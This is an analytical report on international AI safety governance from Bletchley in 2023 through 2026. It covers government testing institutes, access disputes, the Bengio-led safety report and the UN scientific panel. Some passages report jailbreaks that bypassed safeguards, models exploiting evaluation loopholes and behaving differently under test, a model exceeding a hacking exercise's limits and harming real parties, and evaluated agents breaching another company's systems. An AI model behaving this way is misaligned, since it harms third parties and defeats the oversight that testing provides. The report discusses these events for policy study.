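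The complaint was much stronger about the second day. According to Axios, Amba Kak, the head of AI Now, was one of three civil society representatives present when governments and companies discussed testing. Medium-sized technology firms were also unhappy, because the organisers had reserved company invitations for those with the largest models.

The government pointed to its October events and to feedback from "hundreds of UK stakeholders". This is a fair answer to the charge that it consulted nobody, but a worker in Nairobi or Manila could do little more than ask a question on social media.

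Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, used her seat to warn the leaders that they risked entrenching a few firms that already held most of the data, computing power, talent and capital. In *AI Safety Summit*, AlgorithmWatch suspected that some warnings about future AI were meant to protect market power and shape regulation. It compared the 113 million euros technology companies had spent lobbying the EU in a year with the roughly 2 million spent annually by one of the main funds for European campaign groups. The figures show an imbalance, but they cover lobbying on every subject and are not evidence of what companies did at Bletchley.

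Sunak answered that governments had to deal with the companies to check them, since until then developers had been allowed to "mark their own homework". This is hard to dispute for testing, because only the developer can give outsiders access to an unreleased model, but it does not explain why so few independent participants were present when the terms were discussed.

Poorer countries were better represented at Bletchley than in the G7 working group, which included none. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia and the Philippines agreed to the declaration, and every participating country could nominate someone to the panel advising on the State of the Science report. The UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others also announced £80 million for AI projects with African institutions. But this funding was for using AI and did not give recipients a say in how others build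 it. The National did not list any of the six countries among those it named for the small session on the second day.

### Stronger ideas that the summit did not adopt

The fullest record of what participants wanted beyond the declaration is in the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It lists eight "more ambitious policies" for later meetings. Five of them would have placed new demands on developers or governments:

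1. put the voluntary commitments on a legal or regulatory footing;
2. presume that a model is dangerous until someone has shown it to be safe, either for all current models or for those above a certain capability;
3. give governments a role in testing during training, well before release;
4. set limits on how often a system may fail or behave unexpectedly;
5. test systems where people use them, and require an infallible off-switch in critical infrastructure.

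The other three were subjects for debate: openly released models, interference in elections, and how to share AI's benefits fairly.

The summary attributes the first idea to "multiple participants" but does not attribute the second, third or fourth to anyone. Proof of safety had some support outside the leaders' sessions, because participants in the scientists' roundtable on the first day also wanted the burden of proof to stay with the companies selling AI. The summary is the chair's document, so it records what the UK was willing to put on record and does not show how many governments agreed.

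A requirement to prove safety would have been the largest change. Under the G7 code, a developer looks for dangers and reduces those it finds, so a model with no known dangers can go ahead. If proof were required, the same model would have to wait until there was good evidence that it was safe. Drug regulators work this way, but they can rely on clinical trials, whereas the UK's own discussion paper had just reported that tests before release kept missing what AI models could do. Applying the rule strictly in 2023 might have blocked every new frontier model, while applying it loosely would have let through any model that passed a weak test.

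Governments could have agreed on early government testing, or on a legal basis for existing promises, without knowing how to prove that a model was safe. But they would have had to agree on who should have access to the companies' models and whether AI needed new law, and the countries at Bletchley were divided on both. The participants put off all eight subjects to the summits planned in South Korea and France.

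## The 2023 statement on safety testing and what followed

The participants at Bletchley put off their more ambitious ideas, but on the second day a smaller group of governments and companies considered who should test a frontier model before its public release. The UK published their answer, the testing statement, on 2 November 2023. Government institutes have since tested dozens of models. They have always needed the developer's consent, and in September 2026 it became clear that they also needed the US government's goodwill.

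### Who took part and what each side took on

Ten countries and the EU took part: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The ten companies and laboratories were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All were American except Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and Mistral AI, which is French. Neither China nor any Chinese company took part.

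Developers have the most direct duties in the UK government's text. They are responsible for devising and running safety tests, and for finding technical ways to reduce risks and fix vulnerabilities. The companies and people who later use a model share responsibility for using it safely.

Governments of countries where developers build frontier models recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". These evaluations should take place before and after release and cover dangers to national security, public safety and society. A government could fill this role without running tests itself, for instance by making sure that a private auditor ran them. Under Action 1 of the G7 code, by contrast, developers themselves arrange for outside testers.

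Governments of countries where people only use the models have a smaller role. They remain responsible for protecting their citizens, and other governments plan to share test results with them where this can be done "safely, securely and appropriately". For a popular chatbot, nearly every government could qualify, but the wording lets the government holding the results decide who sees them.

This division suited the United States better than the United Kingdom. The UK had the most ambitious testing plans, but most of the models it wanted to test came from California. Under the statement, the home government oversees evaluation and works with other governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities as appropriate". The UK could reasonably expect to be one of those governments, but the statement gave it no right to be included.

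The governments also planned to invest in their own testing ability, exchange staff, collaborate on research and work towards shared methods, with shared standards to follow "in due course". They would look to help developing countries build testing capacity. The UK's contribution was a new AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024.

The participants did not settle which models the institute would test, how long before release it would get them, or what would happen if a model did badly. Axios noted at the time that it was unclear which models would be tested and when.

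### What it means that the chair issued it

The UK government issued two accounts of the session on the same day. The chair's summary of the whole summit is much bolder than the cautious statement on testing.

| Subject | Testing statement | Chair's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | They recognise an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations happen | Countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" |
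| Role of companies | They have responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing" | They agreed to support independent testing of their next models |
| Public investment | Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances", to invest | Countries "committed, depending on their circumstances", to develop state-led evaluation |

The testing statement does not contain the term "state-led" or any promise by a company to hand over a model. The summary adds that the UK welcomed company commitments to allow pre-deployment testing, so some executives may well have made such promises at the meeting. If they did, the statement does not record them, though it names their companies.

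A chair's statement is the host's record of what it understood the participants to have said, and nobody signs it. A participant who later acts differently can say that the chair overstated the point, which is harder to claim about a declaration that governments have agreed line by line. The hedged language of the testing statement suggests that officials from several countries reviewed it before it was issued, whereas the summary reads more like the UK's own view of its summit. Where the two differ, the testing statement is the better guide to what the participants accepted.

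The reactions in the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, also varied a good deal. Singapore agreed to build evaluation tools with the new institute. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, promised that the American and British institutes would work "in lockstep". Germany was noncommittal, "interestedly taking notice" of the institute's foundation. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said voluntary commitments would not be meaningful "without more accountability".

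### The two institutes and the first joint tests

The British institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI the government had set up earlier in 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had told the UK in June that they would give it early access to their models. The testing statement therefore brought more companies and governments into an arrangement that already existed, at least as a promise. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November, and it became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory.

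In April 2024 the two institutes signed an agreement to test models jointly, share research and model access, and transfer staff, according to the AI Security Institute (the British body's current name). In February, the British institute had already begun working with Inria, a French public computing research institute.

Companies were slow to provide the models. Politico reported in April 2024 that, nearly six months after the summit, Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have allowed anything close to pre-deployment testing. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Developers also worried about facing separate tests in every country. This was a fair concern, which the participants at Bletchley had deferred by planning shared methods without specifying them.

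Access improved that summer. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, and the institute shared the results with its US counterpart. In August the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

The two institutes published their first joint test in November 2024. They compared an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with earlier models on biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. In one British test, the model had to break into deliberately vulnerable computer systems. It solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks, against 29% for the best comparison model. The testers also tried known "jailbreaks", which are requests worded to make a model ignore its safeguards, and most worked.

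A second report in December covered OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 45% of the American testers' 40 public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. But o1 did worse than the best comparison model on the British apprentice-level tasks. Two competent teams could rank the same model differently depending on the tasks they chose, which is a good argument for the shared methods that governments had planned at Bletchley.

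Both reports came out after the models were released. The developers had the findings earlier and could act on them, but nobody outside could use the reports to argue for delaying a release. The institutes also cautioned that they had limited time and resources, so a longer study might have found more.

### What later testing found

In early 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute. According to the OECD, its mandate expanded to include cyber threats and hostile uses of AI, in addition to its original work on frontier models. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes continued to test models.

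By October 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models in "voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In December it published its first report on trends across them. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, and that testers could still break the safeguards of every model they tried, though this took 40 times as long as it once had. The UK government added that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them, and that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months.

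The finding about safeguards is the best evidence that this sort of testing does some good. An outside team with no product to sell looks for ways round a safeguard, the developer blocks them, and the next team has to work harder. No one can say how much of the improvement came from the institute, because developers also had their own red teams and a strong commercial reason to avoid scandal.

The institute became more prominent in April 2026, when it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, saying that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only "a handful of organisations" that had both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model,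 before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

It is hard for people outside government to check how complete this access is. In January 2026 a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable because a report on a model's weaknesses can help an attacker. But a list of the models tested would reveal very little about those weaknesses, and without one a company could decline a test unnoticed.

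Cost also limits the tests. An AI agent with more computing power can make more attempts at a task, so it may succeed at one it would fail in a cheaper test. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget evaluations could understate cyber risks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). A reassuring result from a short test before a launch deserves less trust than the same result from a long one.

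Testing can also cause harm. The institute disclosed in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise. The model was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network, but the testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was then their standard practice. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The usual cyber safeguards were off. Testers need to remove these safeguards to measure what a model can do at its most dangerous, so a testing body has to be good at containing models as well as examining them. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access as standard. Its report also provided useful information about the model's behaviour, which a company might have been slower to publish about its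 own product.

### The agreements in force

No single agreement covers all this work. Since the start of 2025, the UK has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that cover safety, research and the use of AI in public services. In the United States, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to reviews before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). OpenAI and Anthropic had made their agreements there in 2024. All of these agreements are voluntary.

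Governments have also signed bilateral agreements, and the UK has the most. The British institute signed one with its Australian counterpart in 2026. The UK government presented it as a way to keep up with risks that no country can tackle alone, "particularly in areas like cyber security". Such agreements let institutes share staff and methods, but the institutes can share a model only if its developer allows it.

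### The international network of institutes

At a second AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments declared that they wanted their institutes to cooperate. This led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. These were nearly the same governments as in the testing statement, except that Kenya had joined and Germany and Italy took part only through the EU. China was again not included.

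The members have run three joint testing exercises, each mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries could get comparable results.

In the first round of testing, done in time for the San Francisco meeting, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model. The testers checked its general knowledge, performance in several languages and tendency to make up facts when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in how each team set up a test could change the scores.

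In the second exercise, in early 2025, testers put harmful requests to two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The requests fell into five groups, such as violent crime, privacy and attempts at jailbreaking. Safeguards were on average slightly weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The institutes also used other AI models to grade the answers, and found that people still had to check the grading. A single institute could hardly have done this work, because few have staff who can judge answers in both Telugu and Kiswahili.

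By July 2025 the network had moved on to testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. One part of the third exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cyber attacks. Much of what the testers learned was again about method, such as how much an agent's score depends on the number of attempts it gets.

The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download. This was sensible, since no member had to ask a company for access. The testing statement, however, was about testing the next generation of models before release. The network has made results easier to compare, but it has not given most of its members unreleased models to test.

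In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", as the new names of the British and American institutes do, and describes the members' joint work better than the old one. According to Reuters, Kendall said in April 2026 that the UK would publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' next meeting, in July. This would be a step towards the "shared methodologies" of the testing statement, but the shared standards that were to follow have not appeared.

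### The access dispute of September 2026

By the summer of 2026, the US government had begun to control who could use the most capable American models. In June it imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. Officials were concerned that people could get round the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

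Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not submitted the model to the British institute, though similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time the institute had not evaluated an Anthropic model before release (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra model the same week.

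The explanation came on 24 September, when Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Their sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, made the request. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

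The American official gave two reasons. One was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners. The other was that "they're American companies". The official added that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

The first reason has some merit. A model that is very good at finding software flaws endangers any system that its owners have not yet patched, so a government might want its own agencies to get access first. But the British institute is a small group of government testers in a close ally, and it finds flaws that American companies can fix. British hospitals and banks are exposed to the same models. The claim that this had always been the policy is harder to accept. Ministers had said in June that the institute received Mythos and Fable before release, and it had tested Astra in September. Both facts fit the official's account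 only if American reviewers had already finished with those models.

On 22 September, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover these models as well as Mythos 5.1. Once a model is on public sale, the institute can at least test the public version. Mythos 5.1 was never on public sale, so the institute could not test it without Anthropic's help.

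On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. According to the Telegraph's account, cited in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a softening of the American stance on international work on AI safety. Narayan confirmed the news in London the next day and said he was "very confident" that the UK could test the latest models. Stan reports that when Bloomberg asked him whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

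Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption lasted about 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The date of the White House's first request is not public.

Neither the US government nor the companies broke any international rule. The American request was fairly consistent with the testing statement, which gives the home government the leading role and has it work with others "as appropriate". It was much less consistent with the 2024 agreement between the two institutes, under which they were to share access to models. That agreement was also non-binding, so the British responded by lobbying.

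### What voluntary access has delivered

The arrangement has produced more than its wording gave reason to expect. Companies with no legal obligation to do so let the British government examine dozens of models, some with their safeguards switched off. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its pre-deployment tests and with bringing skilled engineers into government at salaries below those of the private sector. Evaluators elsewhere, including in the United States, use Inspect, the institute's free testing software.

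The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so a company can refuse or offer only a few days with an early version. It also cannot delay a release. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the Commons in May 2026 that the institute's work "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images". Grok is the chatbot of xAI, one of the companies in the testing statement. The criticism is a little unfair to the institute, which concentrates on security and could not have blocked Grok whatever it found, but it is a reasonable objection to relying on voluntary testing to protect the public from ordinary abuses.

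Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on privileged access. They want it to help British AI evaluation firms become trusted suppliers, and to do more research on problems such as identifying and tracing the actions of AI agents. These changes would keep the institute useful during another dispute, but they would not replace early access, because a government cannot learn what an unreleased model can do by studying older ones.

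Giving the institute a legal right to test would solve only part of the problem. A British law could require developers to submit a model before offering it in the UK, which would overcome a company's own reluctance. In September 2026, though, the obstacle was a request from the companies' own government. If British law had required testing while Washington pressed them not to comply, Anthropic and OpenAI might have released their models in Britain later than everywhere else.

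## The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley

The other lasting project from the Bletchley summit is a scientific report on frontier AI that reviews published research, so it needs no access to unreleased models. Rishi Sunak proposed it in a speech on 26 October 2023, which the UK government published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said governments lacked a shared understanding of the risks and should take inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body through which governments assess climate science.

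### What the countries agreed

On 2 November the countries at the summit agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the state of the science. The terms are in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The UK would provide a secretariat and commission Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award in computer science, to chair the work. An advisory panel would represent the participating countries. The writers would summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier models and identify priorities for further research, but make no recommendations on policy or regulation.

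The participants are the same as the Bletchley Declaration's, with the addition of Mexico. Sunak (2023) exaggerated in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* when he announced that "the whole international community has agreed", since only 29 countries and the EU had. Each government only had to nominate one expert, which probably helps explain how the plan went from a speech to an agreement in a week.

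### Who writes the report and what governments can change

The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Together with the review process for the 2026 edition, they work like this:

1. The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. The writers draft from published research, and outside specialists review the early drafts.
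3. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a full draft.
4. The chair and secretariat try to bring the panel to agreement. If they fail, the chair decides.
5. Panel members who still object can ask for a footnote or appendix stating their view.

A government can therefore choose an adviser and comment through that person, but it cannot veto any of the text. The nominees include officials and academics. For the 2025 edition, the United States nominated Saif Khan of its Commerce Department, and China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

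The UK has a larger role than any other country. It commissioned the report, holds the copyright and runs the secretariat from its AI Security Institute, with help from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The UK government states on its *International AI Safety Report 2025* page that neither governments nor industry influenced the content. Bengio decides the final wording, but British officials collate the panel's comments and coordinate the resulting edits, so they are more involved in the editing than other governments.

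Companies review drafts but have no vote. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft commented on both full editions. OpenAI reviewed only the 2026 edition, and the Chinese developer Zhipu only the 2025 one.

The ban on policy advice makes it easier for rival governments to support the same document. China and the United States can accept a summary of what researchers know about AI and cyber attacks without agreeing on what the law should be. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) adds that neutrality protects an assessment's scientific credibility. The ban doesn't remove politics altogether, because someone still has to decide which risks to cover and how serious to make them sound.

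### How far the climate panel was a model

At the IPCC, scientists write the long technical reports, but representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved every line will find it awkward to reject the findings later, and Pouget and colleagues credit this process with getting the IPCC's conclusions into national and international policy. But the process also slows the work, and a report typically takes five to seven years. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

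The AI report has about a sixth as many governments behind it as the IPCC, and it does not need their approval. The interim version took just over six months and the full one under fifteen. The report also uses some research that has not been peer reviewed, whereas the IPCC relies on peer-reviewed work. Using such research is hard to avoid because AI researchers publish much of their most important work without waiting for a journal.

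Sunak's comparison was therefore loose. The AI report resembles the IPCC's in reviewing existing science and staying neutral on policy, but it lacks the government approval that gives the IPCC's summaries their political weight. Forgoing that approval was the right choice for frontier AI, because a report begun in November 2023 on the IPCC's schedule would appear between late 2028 and late 2030 and describe models that nobody still used.

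### The editions so far

| Edition | Contributors | Who nominated the advisory panel |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 experts | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report, January 2025 | 96 experts | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Second full report, February 2026 | More than 100 experts | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |

Bengio's team presented the interim report at the Seoul summit. The Logic's *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks* called the report "the world's highest-stakes literature review" and said it concluded that the field was moving very fast in an unclear direction.

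The first full report ran to 298 pages, according to GRIP's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*, and part of it was out of date on publication. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before the report came out in late January, OpenAI shared early results from o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors on hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio (2025) added a note at the front of *International AI Safety Report*, acknowledging that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he had thought was out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written, but he had no information on whether o3 itself created major new risks.

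The team published a short update on capabilities in October 2025 and another on safeguards and risk management in November, evidently because a yearly report was too infrequent.

By the second full report, there was more evidence of danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Companies' security analyses also indicated that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyber operations.

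The report also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This matters for the government institutes' work because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass with its dangerous capabilities undetected. A good result before release had therefore become weaker evidence of safety than in 2023.

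The United States, which had backed the 2025 report, declined to back this one. Its withdrawal carried no formal penalty and did not delay publication. Under the IPCC's rules, American officials could have stayed and bargained over each line of the summary. Bengio's rules protected the text from such bargaining, but the report lost the support of the government with the most influence over frontier developers.

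### How the report treats disagreement

The rules require the writers to explain where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The 2025 edition says its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about capabilities, risks and remedies. A disclaimer says the report does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor, the chair or the governments that supported it.

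Ireland's representative used the right to dissent in the interim report, noting a concern that its general tone was "excessively negative". The objection is mild, but the IPCC's method would probably have softened it further, into a sentence that everyone could accept.

Disagreement is widest over forecasts. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. That range is a fair summary of expert opinion, but it is too wide for a minister to plan much around. The team tried to narrow it with new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

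### Criticism of its scope and authority

Pouget and colleagues published the most detailed critique in August 2024, after the interim report. They were friendly critics. One of the two lead authors, Claire Dennis, later appears in the list of the report's secretariat, and Kwan Yee Ng, another author, was one of its writers. They praised the interim report as the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of advanced AI's risks, and then listed its limits:

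- It covered only general-purpose AI, leaving out tools such as facial recognition that already affect many people.
- It dealt with risks, though many countries care as much or more about benefits.
- Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich.
- The UK had set the procedures unilaterally and given the chair full editorial control.
- The writers could not use classified or company data and had no way to take views from the public.

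The complaint about procedure is disputed. According to the UK government, the chair and the advisory panel agreed on the rules. Both accounts could be true if British officials drafted the rules and the panel accepted them.

After a consultation, Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, although some critics had wanted a broader scope. They dropped the 2025 edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They argued that rigorous analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest and that other assessments, including the UN's, would cover the broader concerns. The narrower scope makes sense for a small team with a year to write, but it does little for a government whose main worry is missing out on AI. The 2026 edition does still cover the labour market and human autonomy.

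Company data is a harder problem because developers know things about their newest models that no published paper contains, and the report can use only what they choose to disclose. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the government institutes, could collect this information from companies and pass it on without the sensitive details.

The report also has no permanent host. Pouget and colleagues considered three candidates. The network of AI safety institutes had the expertise but consisted of a few friendly governments. The OECD had experience producing yearly technical reports but had a reputation as a rich countries' club. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, was politically neutral but less securely funded. In 2025 the UK said it would keep the secretariat until countries agreed on a long-term host, and the secretariat was still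 there when the 2026 edition came out.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN set up a separate scientific body with a much wider membership behind it. The UN's advisory body on AI, which Guterres had launched just before Bletchley, recommended a scientific panel, and governments included the proposal in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls an "arduous process". The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025.

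More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 people the secretary-general had recommended, with no more than two of any nationality. They serve as individuals. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, again without prescribing policy. It presents its reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all UN members. According to the panel's *FAQ*, its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

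The UN panel's independence was contentious. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, writes that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts, while richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any means of influence. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, also notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so the panel had to write its own.

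The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI nevertheless released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, only four months after first meeting. The report covered seven areas, from AI science to child safety, and its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. A fuller report is due in 2027.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements, noting only that "no member endorses every point". They also objected that it had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and had warned about developers assessing their own systems while relying heavily on developers' evidence. The panel requires members to disclose their interests, but Tucker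 and colleagues found no individual declarations in the report, and readers cannot judge conflicts of interest without them. Bengio's earlier report has better rules on disagreement, because a dissenting adviser can at least ask for a footnote.

### Whether the two bodies duplicate each other

Pouget and colleagues had proposed dividing the work between the UN and independent scientists. The UN would cover a broad range of subjects, working slowly and with heavy government involvement, as the IPCC does. The scientists would write a faster annual report on advanced AI alone. Pouget and colleagues warned that a UN process led only by scientists might dilute the content on risk and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

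The UN chose a scientist-led panel anyway. The feared dilution has not happened. Tucker and colleagues instead complain that the preliminary report concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers existing harms only thinly.

The overlap became clearer on 21 September 2026, when the panel released its first thematic brief. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people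 could reliably control AI agents. The 2026 safety report also has a chapter on loss of control, so the two bodies, both under Bengio, now cover the same risk.

The UN panel covers benefits, culture and human rights, and every UN member can discuss its findings in the Global Dialogue. The safety report goes into more technical depth on a few frontier risks, and its advisory panel lets participating governments comment on drafts.

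Both bodies review existing research, so each could draw on the other's work. Their connections are mostly personal. Besides Bengio, they include Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, who sat on the safety report's advisory panel for the 2025 edition and now coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Pouget and colleagues had wanted a formal agreement under which the UN would request the independent report each year as an input to its own work. The UN panel's FAQ describes its role as "complementary" to other initiatives but doesn't mention the safety report or any such agreement.

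## Company reporting under the G7 code and the evidence on compliance

The scientific report reviews research on AI as a whole and does not assess whether any particular company follows the G7 code. When the G7 published the code in October 2023, it promised tools for monitoring compliance. The main result is the reporting framework, a questionnaire that organisations answer in public. The OECD runs the framework and had published answers to the latest version from 31 organisations by October 2026, but it does not check whether the answers are true.

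### How the G7 built the reporting framework

Italy made adoption of the code one of the priorities of its 2024 G7 presidency. After ministers met in Trento in March, the G7 members asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring the code's use "by organisations choosing to implement it", as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) puts it. Developers that ignored the code would therefore have nothing to report, which limited the monitoring from the start.

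The OECD tested a draft of the reporting framework between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries, including large technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and AI auditing firms. G7 governments agreed on the questions at the end of 2024, according to a June 2026 guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025.

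### Who may report and what the OECD asks

Organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI may report if they are based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or any other country that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. China is in none of these groups, so developers based there, such as DeepSeek, cannot take part.

The technical test is much looser. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which covers the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), gives the OECD's definition of an advanced AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Even a spam filter fits this definition, so almost any organisation that works with AI meets the test, though the G7 wrote the code for "the most advanced AI systems".

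The first version of the questionnaire had 39 open-ended questions in seven sections. The OECD linked each section to actions in the code.

| Section | Main subjects | Actions in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | Classifying risks, testing, outside experts | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | Reducing risks, data quality, privacy, cybersecurity | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
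| 3. Transparency reporting | Documents on what systems can and cannot do | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| 4. Governance and incident management | Policies, staff training, records of incidents | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
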